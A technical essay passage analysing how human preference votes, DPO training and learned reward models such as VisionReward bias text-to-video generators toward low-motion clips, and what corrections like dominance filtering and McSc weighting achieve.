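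Movement might also attract the eye to some errors and make them easier to notice. When Choi and colleagues let people watch freely, the viewers mostly followed the main moving object and looked toward things that started to move or had just appeared. Raters may therefore look at the dancer's legs for longer in a fast clip than in a calm one. This wouldn't help them much with flicker, which viewers noticed less on fast objects even when looking right at them, but they might notice a deformed leg more often. The experiment with holes doesn't rule this out, because its viewers had only one figure to look at and knew what kinds of damage to expect.

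One kind of distortion can also change how viewers judge another. In Hoang and colleagues' experiment, heavy jitter made medium-sized holes less annoying, while holes made people rate jitter as worse, even in clips without any added jitter. A rater who blames a generated clip's flicker may partly be reacting to pieces of an object that keep disappearing and coming back. Some viewers also reacted more strongly to jitter and others to holes, so when motion hides a fault, it probably changes some raters' votes more than others'.

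### Replaying and pausing

Replaying a clip doesn't seem to undo the masking of jitter. Hoang and colleagues looped clips of about six seconds, and people typically watched each one several times before responding, but they still found jitter less annoying in the faster recordings. Raters can, however, learn from the first viewing where to look on the second, much as participants in Haase and colleagues' experiment could use a line that pointed to the right patch. That should help with a brief error in one place more than with flicker across the whole picture.

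Pausing a video removes the movement, so a malformed hand is as easy to inspect as it would be in a photograph. But flicker and sudden jumps exist only between frames, so a rater who relies on still frames will miss them. Kang and colleagues combined both ways of viewing by playing each clip once in full and then letting workers jump to any frame. They also limited workers to five artifacts per video so that workers would report the ones a typical user would notice instead of searching for every flaw.

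None of these studies had people judge the same clips with and without a pause button. But if movement hides brief deformations, pausing should reveal more of them in fast clips than in slow ones, and so strengthen the preference for low motion. Whether that makes the votes better depends on what the developer wants. If the developer is making clips for people who will watch them once at full speed, a rater who goes frame by frame may penalize a fast dance for errors those viewers would never see.

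### What happens as generators improve

The evidence suggests that generators make more errors when producing fast motion, rather than that viewers get better at spotting them. Real footage scores almost perfectly, and generators can produce clean fast clips when given enough guidance from a real video. In the masking experiments, speed made flicker and jitter less noticeable and had little effect on how noticeable holes were. So if raters notice more artifacts in fast generated clips, those clips most likely contain more. The evidence on how steeply errors rise with speed is much weaker, and comes mainly from an AI model's grades from 2024 and a few examples.

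Better generators will therefore probably weaken the low-motion preference, but masking could make it disappear before fast clips are as free of artifacts as slow ones. The raters from the beginning of this section notice 90% of the artifacts in slow clips and 60% in fast ones. Suppose a new generator makes one artifact in a slow clip and 1.5 in a fast one. The raters will notice 0.9 in each, so if artifacts decide the vote, the preference for the slower clip disappears while the fast clips still contain 50% more artifacts. An even split of votes would therefore not show that a generator has mastered fast motion. The preference should disappear sooner when the artifacts are flicker than when they are missing limbs, which movement hides less well or not at all.

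The trade-off between motion and consistency seems to be weakening, at least across generators. Seedance 2.0 had the highest share of dynamic clips in *AnimationBench* and the highest object consistency of the nine generators that Zhan and colleagues tested. In 2024, the highly ranked generators were the ones whose clips had very little motion. The two benchmarks use different prompts, and Seedance may still make more errors in its fast clips than in its slow ones. It also scores almost a point below real footage on object consistency, so raters have plenty of reasons to reject a fast clip.

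## What human ratings show

If raters reject fast clips because of their artifacts, the slower clip should win more than half of the comparisons in which raters pick a winner. Wu and colleagues had both clips from about 10,000 such comparisons, so they could have measured motion with an optical-flow network and counted how often the winner moved less. With that many pairs, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, so even a 52% win rate for the slower clip would be distinguishable from an even split. They don't report this count. They infer how people voted mainly from the drop in motion after training, which DPO could have caused even if winners and losers had moved equally.

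The labeling procedure makes votes for the slower clip plausible, since none of its three criteria (text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency) covers the amount of motion. A reviewer corrected the raters' mistakes, which protects the labels against carelessness but does little to protect them against a preference for low motion. Someone using the same three criteria has little reason to overturn a vote for a clean clip with little movement, unless the clip leaves out something the prompt asks for.

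About two thirds of the 30,000 pairs ended in a tie. If the slower clip had won 60% of the rest, it would have won 6,000 comparisons and lost 4,000. That is a clear majority in the training data, which contains no ties, but the wins would make up only 20% of all comparisons and the losses 13%. The preference could therefore strongly affect a generator even if raters see no clear winner most of the time.

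### A weak correlation in pairwise votes

The votes that Wu and colleagues cite in support come from Xu and colleagues, who published the Spearman correlation between the answers to each of VisionReward's 64 questions and people's preferences. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that clips with a "yes" tended to lose. The table gives the correlations for the questions about movement, and how often the model answered each one correctly on a separate set of 1,000 videos.

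| Question | Correlation with preference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object's motion highly dynamic? | −0.079 | 78% |
| Is the object's motion dynamic? | −0.024 | 69% |
| Is the object's motion not minimal? | −0.009 | 71% |
| Is the object's motion not static? | −0.014 | 67% |
| Is the camera motion highly dynamic? | −0.054 | 87% |
| Is the camera motion dynamic? | −0.062 | 81% |
| Is the camera motion not minimal? | −0.061 | 72% |
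| Is the camera motion not static? | −0.059 | 58% |
| Is the smoothness of the object's movement very good? | +0.263 | 60% |
| Is the object's movement completely realistic? | +0.338 | 67% |

Wu and colleagues summarize these results by saying that preference correlates negatively with object motion and positively with smoothness. The signs are right, but the correlations differ greatly in size. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 0.6% for highly dynamic objects and 11% for completely realistic movement.

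Whether −0.079 could be due to chance depends on how many comparisons it is based on, which Xu and colleagues don't state separately. They fitted VisionReward's weights to 1,795 pairs. If the correlations come from the same pairs, a correlation due to chance alone would fall within about 0.046 of zero 95% of the time. The result for highly dynamic objects and the four results for camera motion lie outside that range, and the results for the three milder object questions lie well inside it. With 1,000 comparisons, the range would widen to about 0.062, and only the result for highly dynamic objects would clearly remain outside.

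All eight correlations for the amount of motion are negative, but the questions largely repeat one another, since a highly dynamic clip also counts as dynamic, as not minimal and as not static. For objects, only the top grade of motion has a notable correlation. If raters preferred still clips, we would expect a clearly negative value for "not static" as well. The pattern fits a dislike of the fastest clips better, although the difference between −0.079 and −0.014 may be partly chance.

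Even a correlation this small can go with a noticeable preference. Suppose Xu and colleagues compared the vote on each pair with the difference between the two clips' answers. If the answers differ in a share $f$ of the pairs, and the clip with the "yes" wins a share $p$ of those, the correlation is roughly

$$\rho = \sqrt{f}\,(2p-1)$$

If the answers differ in every pair, −0.079 means that the less dynamic clip would win 54% of the time. If they differ in only a quarter of the pairs, it would win 58% of that quarter. The longer answer won about as often in WebGPT. For completely realistic movement, the same calculation has the more realistic clip winning between 67% and 84% of the time.

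The answers probably come from the VisionReward model, not from people, and the model makes mistakes. Random mistakes pull a correlation toward zero. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the model is right 78% of the time, random mistakes multiply the correlation by 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56, so the true value for highly dynamic objects would be about −0.14. The same correction for completely realistic movement gives slightly more than 1, which is impossible, so the model's mistakes on that question are probably not random. It may tend to answer "yes" for any clip that looks good, and raters prefer those clips too. The table could understate the effect of fast motion and overstate the effect of realism.

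These correlations can't separate a dislike of motion from a dislike of artifacts. The clips came from three 2024 generators (CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and Open-Sora), and the calculation doesn't control for their artifacts. A rater who likes motion but votes for stiller clips to avoid artifacts would produce the same negative correlations. A regression on all 64 answers at once might have separated the two, but the one Xu and colleagues ran set every negative weight to zero.

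### Ratings of five early generators

An older study, *EvalCrafter* (Liu, Cun and colleagues, 2023), found a much stronger negative correlation. The group collected ratings of about 2,500 clips from five generators. For each aspect, seven people scored the clips from 1 to 5. The aspects were visual quality, match with the prompt, motion quality, temporal consistency and how much they liked the clip. Of the 8,647 scores, the group kept the 1,024 it considered most objective and professional. In the motion category, the Spearman correlation between these scores and a clip's average optical flow was −0.43. The group concluded that more movement doesn't ensure that people like a clip, and that most of the clips its raters liked had only slight movement.

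The trouble is that the five generators differed in a good deal more than movement:

| Generator | Frames per second | Average flow between frames | Technical quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | 24 | 0.5 | 65 |
| Gen-2 | 24 | 0.7 | 77 |
| ZeroScope | 8 | 4.5 | 40 |
| ModelScope | 8 | 7.0 | 33 |
| Floor33 | 8 | 9.3 | 53 |

Technical quality is an automatic score for distortions such as noise. The two generators with the least motion also had the fewest such distortions, so people who wanted a clean picture would have preferred their clips. Among the other three, quality did not fall steadily as motion increased, and Floor33 had the most motion and the best technical quality. The negative correlation may therefore be due in large part to the difference between two good generators and three worse ones. Calculating the correlation separately within each generator would show how much of it remains.

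Frame rate could also explain part of the result. An object moving at a given speed travels a third as far between frames at 24 frames per second as it does at 8. If the group calculated the flow at each clip's own frame rate, Pika and Gen-2 got lower values partly for that reason. Multiplying their values by three to correct for this gives 1.5 and 2.1, still well below the others. The higher frame rate also makes movement look smoother, so it would have raised the ratings while lowering the measured flow.

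One result in *EvalCrafter* suggests that raters undervalued motion that the prompt called for. *EvalCrafter* checks whether the amount of movement in a clip fits the prompt, counting motion as large if the average flow exceeds 5. Clips that passed this check tended to receive lower motion ratings, with a correlation of −0.22. Gen-2 ranked only seventh of eight generators on the check, yet the raters, who saw five of the eight, gave it the best scores for motion quality. They were told to judge whether the movement was correct, so a missing action should have lowered their scores. The check is crude, though, and a fixed threshold on flow between frames is harder to reach at 24 frames per second than at 8.

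The raters also liked Gen-2's clips best overall, although these matched the prompts relatively poorly. The group took this as a sign that people put visual appeal before the prompt. If so, raters would also tend to forgive a clip that lacks the requested motion, such as one of a dancer who stands still. The group may have encouraged this by supplying three pictures from an image generator in case a rater didn't understand a prompt. Such pictures show what a dancer should look like but not how the dancer should move.

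### Copies with repeated frames

Changing only the movement in a clip can show whether raters react to movement itself. Li and colleagues did something like this in a November 2026 study of 30 edited videos, 20 from an in-house editing model and 10 from VE-Bench, a public collection of edits with human ratings. A hold-2 copy shows every second frame twice, in place of the frame after it, and a hold-4 copy shows every fourth frame four times, in place of the next three. The copies last as long as the originals.

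Twenty-five people recruited through Prolific cast 500 votes, five in each of 100 trials. In each trial, two clips played side by side in a loop, in random order, and raters had to watch for a minimum time. They answered on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B", which Li and colleagues reduced to a choice between the clips. All 25 raters passed two attention checks with obvious answers.

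The originals won 96% of the votes against the hold-2 copies (95% confidence interval 92–98%) and 98% against the hold-4 copies (94–99%). These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the five votes on each pair are not fully independent, but no reasonable correction would bring the results near 50%. As a control, raters compared pairs of genuine edits. The first edit in each pair won 62% of 50 votes (48–74%), so an even split is quite possible.

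Repeating frames doesn't reduce how far objects travel, however. Suppose a ball moves 10 pixels from each frame to the next. In the hold-2 copy, it stays still for one step and then jumps 20 pixels. In the hold-4 copy, it stays still for three steps and then jumps 40. All three clips average 10 pixels per step, so the copies have as much motion as the original when measured by average optical flow. They are less smooth, though, and a video with 24 frames per second looks as if it had 12 or 6. The votes show that people dislike choppy movement, but they are almost no evidence on whether people would choose a slower clip.

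Only a frozen copy would have removed the movement, and raters never compared one with the original in a scored trial. Li and colleagues also built a copy that moves less without stuttering. It stretches the first fifth of a video over the full length by blending neighboring frames, so everything moves at a fifth of its original speed. They used this version to test reward models but didn't show it to raters. Showing it to raters would have been an imperfect test, because blending can leave faint double images, but it would have measured much more directly whether people like slow clips.

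The wording of the question is another reason for caution. Raters had to say which video "better executes the instruction", and the instruction described an edit, such as a change of clothes. The copies consist entirely of frames from the original, so they carry out the edit equally well. With no other difference between the clips, even a small annoyance could decide nearly every vote. We learn that raters noticed and disliked the stutter, but not how much they disliked it. In an independent pair, a rater may have to weigh missing motion against a deformed hand, and no rater in this study faced that choice.

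In another comparison, Li and colleagues warped the first frame of an edit to follow the motion in a different video, so the result moved coherently but in a way unrelated to the scene. The original won all 150 votes. People evidently don't welcome just any movement, although warping a single frame for several seconds also distorts the picture.

VE-Bench's own ratings better show how people respond to the amount of motion in unaltered clips. Across 120 edits from eight editing models, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.09 between motion and the average human rating. With so few clips, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.27 and 0.09. That range includes zero and a correlation as weak as VisionReward's, but not one as strong as the −0.43 in *EvalCrafter*. TokenFlow and Text2Video-Zero produced almost the same amount of motion, but TokenFlow had the highest average rating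 of the eight models (5.70) and Text2Video-Zero had the lowest (2.94).

Ratings correlated more strongly (+0.40) with how closely an edit followed the source video's movement. Good edits presumably preserve other things too, so movement can't explain all of this correlation, but the result is consistent with raters wanting the right amount of motion rather than simply less. For an edited video, the source determines the right amount, but someone rating a generated video has only the prompt, which often doesn't specify the pace.

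### How the question affects the vote

Like Wu and colleagues' criteria, those in *Dual-IPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) favor calm clips. *Dual-IPO* collected human rankings and scores to train a reward model. People judged four CogVideoX-2B videos per prompt on text-video consistency, content faithfulness and motion smoothness. Motion smoothness favors a nearly static clip in much the same way as temporal consistency does.

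The same invented rater can illustrate how far a question might shift the votes, again choosing between the slow clip (motion 0.2, artifacts 0.24) and the fast one (motion 0.8, artifacts 0.66). The chances of choosing the slow clip follow from the Bradley–Terry formula:

| What the rater considers | Score | Chance of choosing the slow clip |
|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of motion | $m$ | 35% |
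| Everything | $m - 2a$ | 56% |
| Only artifacts | $-2a$ | 70% |

The same person comparing the same two clips may thus appear to like motion, dislike it slightly or dislike it strongly, depending on the question. Real raters won't follow their instructions this exactly. Someone asked to judge only artifacts may still favor a clip for its lively dancing, and someone asked to judge only movement may mark it down for a distorted leg. The differences between real questions should therefore be smaller than those in the table, but they could still shift the majority from the faster clip to the slower one.

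Temporal consistency is probably the criterion that most favors slow clips. In *EvalCrafter*, people's consistency ratings followed warping error closely, with an absolute correlation of 0.69. Warping error is the difference between the real next frame and a prediction made by shifting the current frame's pixels along the estimated optical flow. A frozen clip has almost none. In Li and colleagues' measurements on VE-Bench, the average fell from 33.2 for the original edits to 0.03 for frozen copies. This doesn't prove that people would give a frozen clip top marks for consistency, but a rater who looks for consistency among ordinary generated clips will often choose one that moves little.

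When Wu and colleagues tested their finished generators, they asked participants to compare clips on the three criteria from the labeling stage and, separately, on dynamic degree. The generator tuned on ordinary independent pairs did about as well as DenseDPO on the three original criteria but clearly worse on dynamic degree. So people could see the missing motion when asked about it, but their ratings on the other criteria did not reflect it. If the original raters had also judged dynamic degree, the developers could have spotted pairs in which the winner was cleaner but moved less.

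Questions about the amount of motion also need careful wording. If raters are asked which clip moves more, their answers will roughly estimate optical flow, and the video of a meditating monk will score lower than one in which the monk fidgets. If they are asked which clip has better motion, they may judge smoothness instead. *PhyMotion*'s question about pace avoids both problems because it ties the answer to the requested action and lets raters mark a clip down for being too fast or too slow.

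## How the preference enters training pairs and the tuned generator

DPO receives only a winner and a loser for each pair, whatever question raters answer. A slight low-motion preference can still affect the tuned generator, because training adds up whatever the winners have in common. In the earlier model, the slow clip has a motion of 0.2 and the fast clip 0.8. If the slow clip wins 56% of 1,000 decided pairs of these clips, the winners' average motion is 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.464, and the losers' is 0.536.

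That gap is only about an eighth of the difference between the two clips in any one pair, but it is consistent. If raters had no preference, the slow clip would win at least 560 of 1,000 pairs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 repeats of the comparison.

At the start of DPO, every pair has equal weight in pulling the generator toward its winner and away from its loser. The 440 pairs with fast winners cancel 440 of the pairs with slow winners, leaving a net pull of 120 pairs toward less motion. Differences unrelated to the votes cancel almost completely. For example, if dancers wear red jackets about equally often in winners and losers, the generator learns almost no preference for or against red jackets.

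If motion were the only difference the network could learn, this pull would stop once $-\beta\,[s(\text{slow}) - s(\text{fast})]$ reached ln(560/440), about 0.24, because going further would raise the loss on the 440 pairs more than it lowered the loss on the 560. But Wu and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with 256 pairs per step, so each of their roughly 10,000 pairs came up about 26 times. With that much repetition, a large network may memorize individual labels, in which case that limit no longer holds.

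### How building the pairs can strengthen the preference

Two thirds of Wu and colleagues' 30,000 comparisons were dropped as ties, which probably made the remaining votes more lopsided. The slow and fast clips above differ in score by 0.24, so the plain Bradley–Terry formula has the slow clip winning 56% of comparisons. For the same clips and rater, the version that allows for ties, with the setting used for VideoReward, has the slow clip winning 20%, the fast clip winning 14%, and the rest tied. The slow clip then wins 60% of the decided pairs.

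Each label also applies to the whole five-second clip. If a rater rejects a fast clip that shows four seconds of good dancing and then a melting leg, training pushes the generator away from the good seconds too. Likewise, when a slow clip wins, training pushes the generator toward all of it, including the seconds in which nothing happens.

Developers who label automatically often make four clips per prompt and keep only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. *VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this for 10,000 prompts. Selecting extremes widens the gap in every trait correlated with the score. Suppose score and motion are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.1. In a random pair, the winner moves less than the loser by 0.11 standard deviations on average. Between the best and worst of four clips, the average gap is 0.21 standard deviations.

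An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that a generator can learn even when only a slim majority of labels match the raters' choices. They randomly reversed 40% of the labels in a version of their own method, leaving 60% that matched. VisionReward's score for temporal consistency still rose from 0.354 to 0.556, compared with 0.632 when all the labels were intact. The gain in visual quality was about a third of what intact labels produced. The group didn't try reversing half the labels, which would have shown how much of the improvement DPO produces when the labels carry no information.

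They also found that DPO can teach a model a consistent difference between clips that nobody intended to teach. In one trial, they generated each pair of clips from a real video, giving one clip more guidance from that video than the other. Raters usually preferred the clip with more guidance. The training loss quickly became low, but the generator's videos didn't improve. They suspect that the network learned to recognize statistical traces of the guidance instead of what raters liked. The amount of motion could be a similar shortcut, since telling a nearly static clip from a moving one is much easier than spotting a wrong finger.

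### What ordinary DPO did to motion

Wu and colleagues tested ordinary DPO on two sets of prompts that call for movement. VideoJAM-bench has 128 prompts, ranging from human actions to physical phenomena, and MotionBench has 419 prompts about people and other subjects in action. The table gives scores before and after training on the roughly 10,000 human-labeled independent pairs. Imaging quality measures how free a video is from distortions such as noise and blur.

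| Measure | VideoJAM-bench, before | After | MotionBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree (VBench) | 84.16 | 80.25 | 83.69 | 72.55 |
| Imaging quality (VBench) | 55.85 | 60.38 | 56.26 | 61.20 |
| Subject consistency (VBench) | 88.29 | 91.21 | 88.23 | 91.45 |
| Motion smoothness (VBench) | 92.40 | 93.43 | 93.56 | 97.43 |
| Dynamic score (VisionReward) | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.840 | 0.709 |

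Dynamic degree fell while every other measure in the table rose, and the size of the fall depends heavily on the prompts. With five clips per prompt, the 3.9-point fall on VideoJAM-bench amounts to about 25 of 640 clips, which could just about be chance. The 11.1-point fall on MotionBench amounts to about 233 of 2,095 clips, far too many to be chance.

Dynamic degree may also understate the change because it uses a fixed threshold. On VideoJAM-bench, VisionReward's dynamic score fell by 21%, while the share of dynamic clips fell by only 5%.

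Further training does not by itself lower motion. Tuning the same generator on about 55,000 real videos instead of preference pairs left its dynamic degree at 83.25 on VideoJAM-bench and 84.93 on MotionBench, close to where it began.

Xu and colleagues saw a larger relative drop with CogVideoX-5B, an open video generator. After DPO on about 5,000 pairs, its dynamic score fell from 0.053 to 0.034. Its score for how well objects keep their shape rose from 0.653 to 0.741, and its score for matching the prompt fell from 1.733 to 1.697.

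This dynamic score may reflect only camera motion. VisionReward's published weights are zero for all four questions about the motion of objects. A clip earns 0.112 if the camera motion is highly dynamic and another 0.052 if it is not minimal, for a maximum of 0.164. If Xu and colleagues used those weights, the drop shows that the camera moved less, and a change in object motion would not have affected the score. Wu and colleagues must have calculated their version differently, since their values are far above 0.164.

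*VideoDPO* reports that VideoCrafter2's dynamic degree fell from 42.50 to 32.64, a drop similar in size to the one on MotionBench. Wu and colleagues cite this as the same problem, but the other results don't fit that explanation well. Smoothness also fell, from 97.73 to 92.18, as did subject consistency, from 96.85 to 95.69, so stability didn't improve at the expense of motion. The gains were mostly in how accurately the videos matched the prompt's content, such as showing the right scene. The same procedure raised the dynamic degree of two other generators, slightly for T2V-Turbo (27.78 to 29.86) and more clearly for CogVideo (31.25 to 38.89).

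### What a fall in motion can prove about raters

Of these three studies, only Wu and colleagues' used pairs that people had labeled. VisionReward determined the winners for CogVideoX-5B, and a formula called OmniScore determined them for *VideoDPO*. OmniScore adds up automatic measures of quality and gives dynamic degree the same positive weight as smoothness, flicker and subject consistency. Motion in VideoCrafter2 fell even though no person had labeled the pairs and OmniScore rewards movement. The three measures of stability, which all favor still clips, may have outweighed the one that favors motion.

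The name "ordinary DPO" doesn't show whether humans or a reward model labeled the training pairs. In *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026), for example, the baseline described as standard offline DPO gets its labels from VideoReward, a reward model. If such a baseline loses motion, a reader could easily blame human annotators who never saw the clips. Reward models learn from human votes, so they may pass on a human preference, but they can also add errors of their own.

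Motion can drop sharply even without preference pairs. When Li and colleagues tuned the video editor UniVideo to maximize an automatic reward, movement fell by 61% on videos that originally had real motion, while the results matched the text better.

The DPO loss does not inherently push motion up or down. *TeleBoost* (2026) uses it to make a generator unlearn static frames and other faults by using clips with those faults as the losers in training pairs. Xu and colleagues' results with a smaller generator, CogVideoX-2B, also suggest that the effect on motion depends on the preference labels. The dynamic score barely moved when the reward model VideoScore supplied the preferences (0.047 to 0.046), but fell to 0.036 with VisionReward.

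Of the three results, only the human-labeled one from Wu and colleagues is direct evidence about raters, and even there the drop in motion could come from DPO pushing the model away from the losing videos. The group's later tests make that less likely, since training on pairs with matched motion reduced movement less on MotionBench and not at all on VideoJAM-bench. Training on the same independent pairs with randomly shuffled labels would be a more direct check. If motion fell just as much, the raters' votes could not be the cause.

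### Keeping only winners that are no worse on anything

Xu and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by filtering pairs. Under their dominance rule, they kept a pair only if the winner scored at least as high as the loser on each of VisionReward's nine dimensions, which include prompt alignment, stability, physics and motion.

Without the rule, 1,456 of 5,270 pairs (28%) had a winner that was worse on at least one dimension. To get about as many pairs with the rule in place, the group lowered the minimum lead in total score from 0.8 to 0.6. CogVideoX-5B then had a dynamic score of 0.042, compared with 0.034 without the rule and 0.053 before training. Its overall score was also slightly higher than without the rule (4.573 against 4.515), and its match with the prompt improved, whereas it had slipped without the rule.

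The rule thus recovered less than half of the lost motion, even though it prevents any winner from having a lower dynamic score than its loser. The fall from 0.047 to 0.036 on CogVideoX-2B also happened with the rule applied. If the scores measured motion perfectly, imitating the winners could not explain either result.

They don't capture it perfectly, because two clips can receive the same yes-or-no answers while one moves noticeably less, and VisionReward gets some answers wrong. With the published weights, the rule also ignores objects, so a pair passes even if the winner shows a motionless dancer and the loser a lively one, as long as the camera moves equally in both. If clips with still subjects also tend to have calmer cameras, training on such winners could lower the camera score indirectly. The push away from losers could also lower it.

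A stricter version of the rule might catch more of this. Xu and colleagues tried comparing clips on each question separately, but they report only the overall score for that test, which was lower (4.514). Measuring optical flow in both clips would be a simpler safeguard and would not depend on a reward model's answers.

Even a perfect version of the rule would discard useful comparisons. A fast clip with one small flaw may be better than a dull, clean one, but the rule excludes that pair, just as it excludes pairs where the dull clip is better. The generator therefore gets no training examples that show how much imperfection is acceptable in exchange for good movement.

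### Counting the faster clip more

Yang and colleagues keep all the pairs and change how much each clip counts. The method in *McSc*, published in November 2025, starts with a reward model trained on people's judgments of about 121,000 videos. It scores the candidate clips for each prompt, and the best and the worst form a pair. It also scores how much the objects ($om$) and the camera ($cm$) move in each clip. These scores set a weight for the winner and one for the loser:

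$$w_w = 0.5 + \sigma\big[(s^{om}_w - s^{om}_l) + (s^{cm}_w - s^{cm}_l)\big], \qquad w_l = 2 - w_w$$

If both clips move equally, both weights are 1 and the method is ordinary DPO. Suppose the winner scores one point lower than the loser on both object motion and camera motion. The differences sum to −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12, so the winner's weight is 0.62 and the loser's is 1.38. If the winner instead scores one point higher on both, the weights swap.

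The stated purpose is to weaken the influence of winners that move little. Whether the weights achieve this depends on how they enter the loss, which the paper gives as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,w_w\, r(x^w) - w_l\, r(x^l)\,]\big)$$

Yang and colleagues call $r$ a reward that training should increase for the winner, but $r$ is the earlier error difference $s$, which training lowers for the winner. A weight of 0.62 on a slow winner therefore makes the generator imitate it less, as intended, but a weight of 1.38 on the fast loser pushes the generator away from it more strongly, which works against that aim.

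Since $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, the formula gives each clip a weight of 0.5 plus the sigmoid of a difference, its own motion score minus the other clip's. The faster clip therefore counts more whether it wins or loses. For the 1,000 pairs from the beginning of this section, with motion scores two points apart, the net pulls at the start of training are as follows. Positive numbers mean that the generator moves toward such clips, and an ordinary pair pulls on each of its clips with a force of 1.

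| Training method | Slow clips | Fast clips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | +120 | −120 |
| McSc's formula | +74 | −166 |
| Whole pair multiplied by the winner's weight | −261 | +261 |

With McSc's formula, the generator imitates slow clips less than under ordinary DPO but avoids fast clips more. The difference between the two columns is 240 in both cases, so the overall pressure toward low motion is the same. Imitation and avoidance also no longer balance, because total avoidance is now greater. Multiplying the whole pair by the winner's weight, as in the last row, would be a simpler correction, because a slow winner would then reduce both the imitation of that clip and the avoidance of the losing one.

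The published formula could still help, because giving more weight to every fast clip may teach the generator more about what separates good fast movement from bad. This would work best if fast clips won at least half of their comparisons, because the heavier weight would then not push the generator away from them on balance.

The reported results are better than the arithmetic suggests:

| VideoCrafter2 version | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency |
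|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.50 | 97.73 | 96.85 |
| Tuned on winners only | 40.06 | 96.15 | 95.90 |
| *VideoDPO* | 32.64 | 92.18 | 95.69 |
| McSc, object motion only | 40.57 | 96.07 | 96.04 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 38.65 | 95.33 | 96.79 |
| McSc, both | 43.26 | 97.88 | 97.24 |

The full method scores slightly above the original generator on all three measures, and using both kinds of motion in the weights works better than using either alone. This suggests that the weights help, or that the code differs from the printed formula. But the comparison with *VideoDPO* changes the labels as well as the loss. It has no row for ordinary DPO on McSc's own labels, so we can't tell how much of the 10.6-point lead over *VideoDPO* comes from the weights. The new reward model may simply have picked winners with more motion.

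### Whether the correction overrules the raters

Yang and colleagues say they want the generator to favor videos with more motion "even if other qualities are slightly lower". But raters may have already weighed those qualities and decided against the motion. If so, a generator corrected toward more motion might produce clips that the hypothetical rater described earlier, who likes movement but minds artifacts more, would reject.

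On their project page, Yang and colleagues argue that annotators rate low-motion clips more favorably overall because these clips score higher on static aspects of quality. They therefore don't take the votes at face value. In their view, the overall vote combines static quality and motion, which a developer wants to improve separately.

That argument is reasonable if raters object to artifacts and not to movement. They are then right to choose the clean clip of the two, but it would be wrong to conclude that videos should move less, since raters would have liked a fast clip without the artifacts more. The argument is weaker if people would still choose the slower clip when both are clean. McSc's evidence doesn't show which is the case, because it rests on a reward model's scores.

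In 100 sets of videos, people preferred the finished McSc generator to both *VideoDPO* and the version tuned only on winners, on motion and visual quality as well as overall. So the extra motion apparently didn't make them prefer either alternative. A comparison with the same generator trained without the weights would be more informative, since it would show whether people prefer videos made with the correction.

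The weights also do not depend on the prompt. The examples on the project page include a stop sign "in a still frame" and a truck slowing to a halt. For prompts like these, reducing the weight of a slower winner may discard a good label.

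## How learned reward models inherit the preference or add their own

A reward model can come to favor low-motion clips in two ways. It can inherit the preference from its training labels, if the raters tended to choose the slower clip. It can also develop a preference that no rater had, if it barely detects movement and gives high scores to stable images. Better labels would help with an inherited preference, but they can do little if the model barely detects movement.

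### What earns points from VisionReward

VisionReward is the easiest model to check for a copied preference, because Xu and colleagues published the weights of its 64 yes-or-no questions. To find the weights, they counted each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, and compared the answers for the two clips in a pair. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the answers to question $i$ for clips A and B, and $w_i$ is the question's weight, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

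$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i\,(a_i - b_i)\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's reward written as a sum of weighted answers. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the human choices as closely as possible. Adding up the published weights by topic gives the most that a clip can earn for each:

| Topic of the questions | Maximum points |
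|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 2.348 |
| Fine detail, realistic movement, correct lettering | 1.207 |
| Shape of objects, at the start and throughout | 0.864 |
| Color, lighting and sharpness | 0.819 |
| Stability | 0.421 |
| Physics | 0.394 |
| Amount of camera motion | 0.164 |
| Composition | 0.060 |
| Amount of object motion | 0 |
| Safety | 0 |

Freezing a clip by repeating one of its frames can lower its score by at most 0.164 points for camera motion, with no loss for the amount of object motion. It can raise the score by up to 0.448 points because objects keep their shape throughout, 0.269 because the image quality is very stable, and 0.126 because the camera movement has no obvious flaws. The possible gains total 0.843 points, about five times the possible loss.

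The frozen copy should also lose points on realistic movement (0.439) and for failing to show the action in the prompt. But this requires the model to detect that nothing happens, and it correctly identifies whether an object is static only 67% of the time. A frozen copy can therefore outscore the original even though no weight penalizes motion.

The fitting method reset negative weights to zero, so no question could end up with one. Xu and colleagues had phrased the questions so that a "yes" should count in a video's favor, and they attributed the negative weights to overlap between questions. An unrestricted regression almost never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a zero here usually means that a negative weight would have fitted the votes slightly better. That is probably true of all four questions about object motion.

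The weights for object motion may be negative because the questions overlap, so they don't establish that raters disliked moving objects. Outside the safety category, 31 of the 60 questions have a weight of zero. One of them is "Is it clear?", even though clips with a "yes" to that question tended to win (a correlation of 0.29), presumably because other questions, such as those about fine detail, had already captured the benefit of a clear picture.

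The camera questions are a little more informative. All four have slightly negative correlations with human preference, but two have positive weights in the regression. We would expect this if raters like camera movement but vote against the artifacts that come with it, because the regression accounts for the artifacts through other questions. The weights are small, though, and Xu and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

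### Frozen copies of 10,000 videos

Wu and colleagues tested whether reward models favor still clips. They sampled 10,000 of the five-second videos they had generated for ordinary DPO, made a frozen copy of each by repeating one frame 121 times, and had VisionReward and VideoReward score both versions. Across four choices of frame, VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher in 68% to 71% of cases, and VideoReward did so in 18% to 20%.

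They say VisionReward picked up the raters' low-motion preference because it learned its weights from people's overall choices. VideoReward averages separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt, which they say keeps it from being biased toward any one of the three. They recommend training reward models on separate scores instead of overall votes, but call their analysis preliminary.

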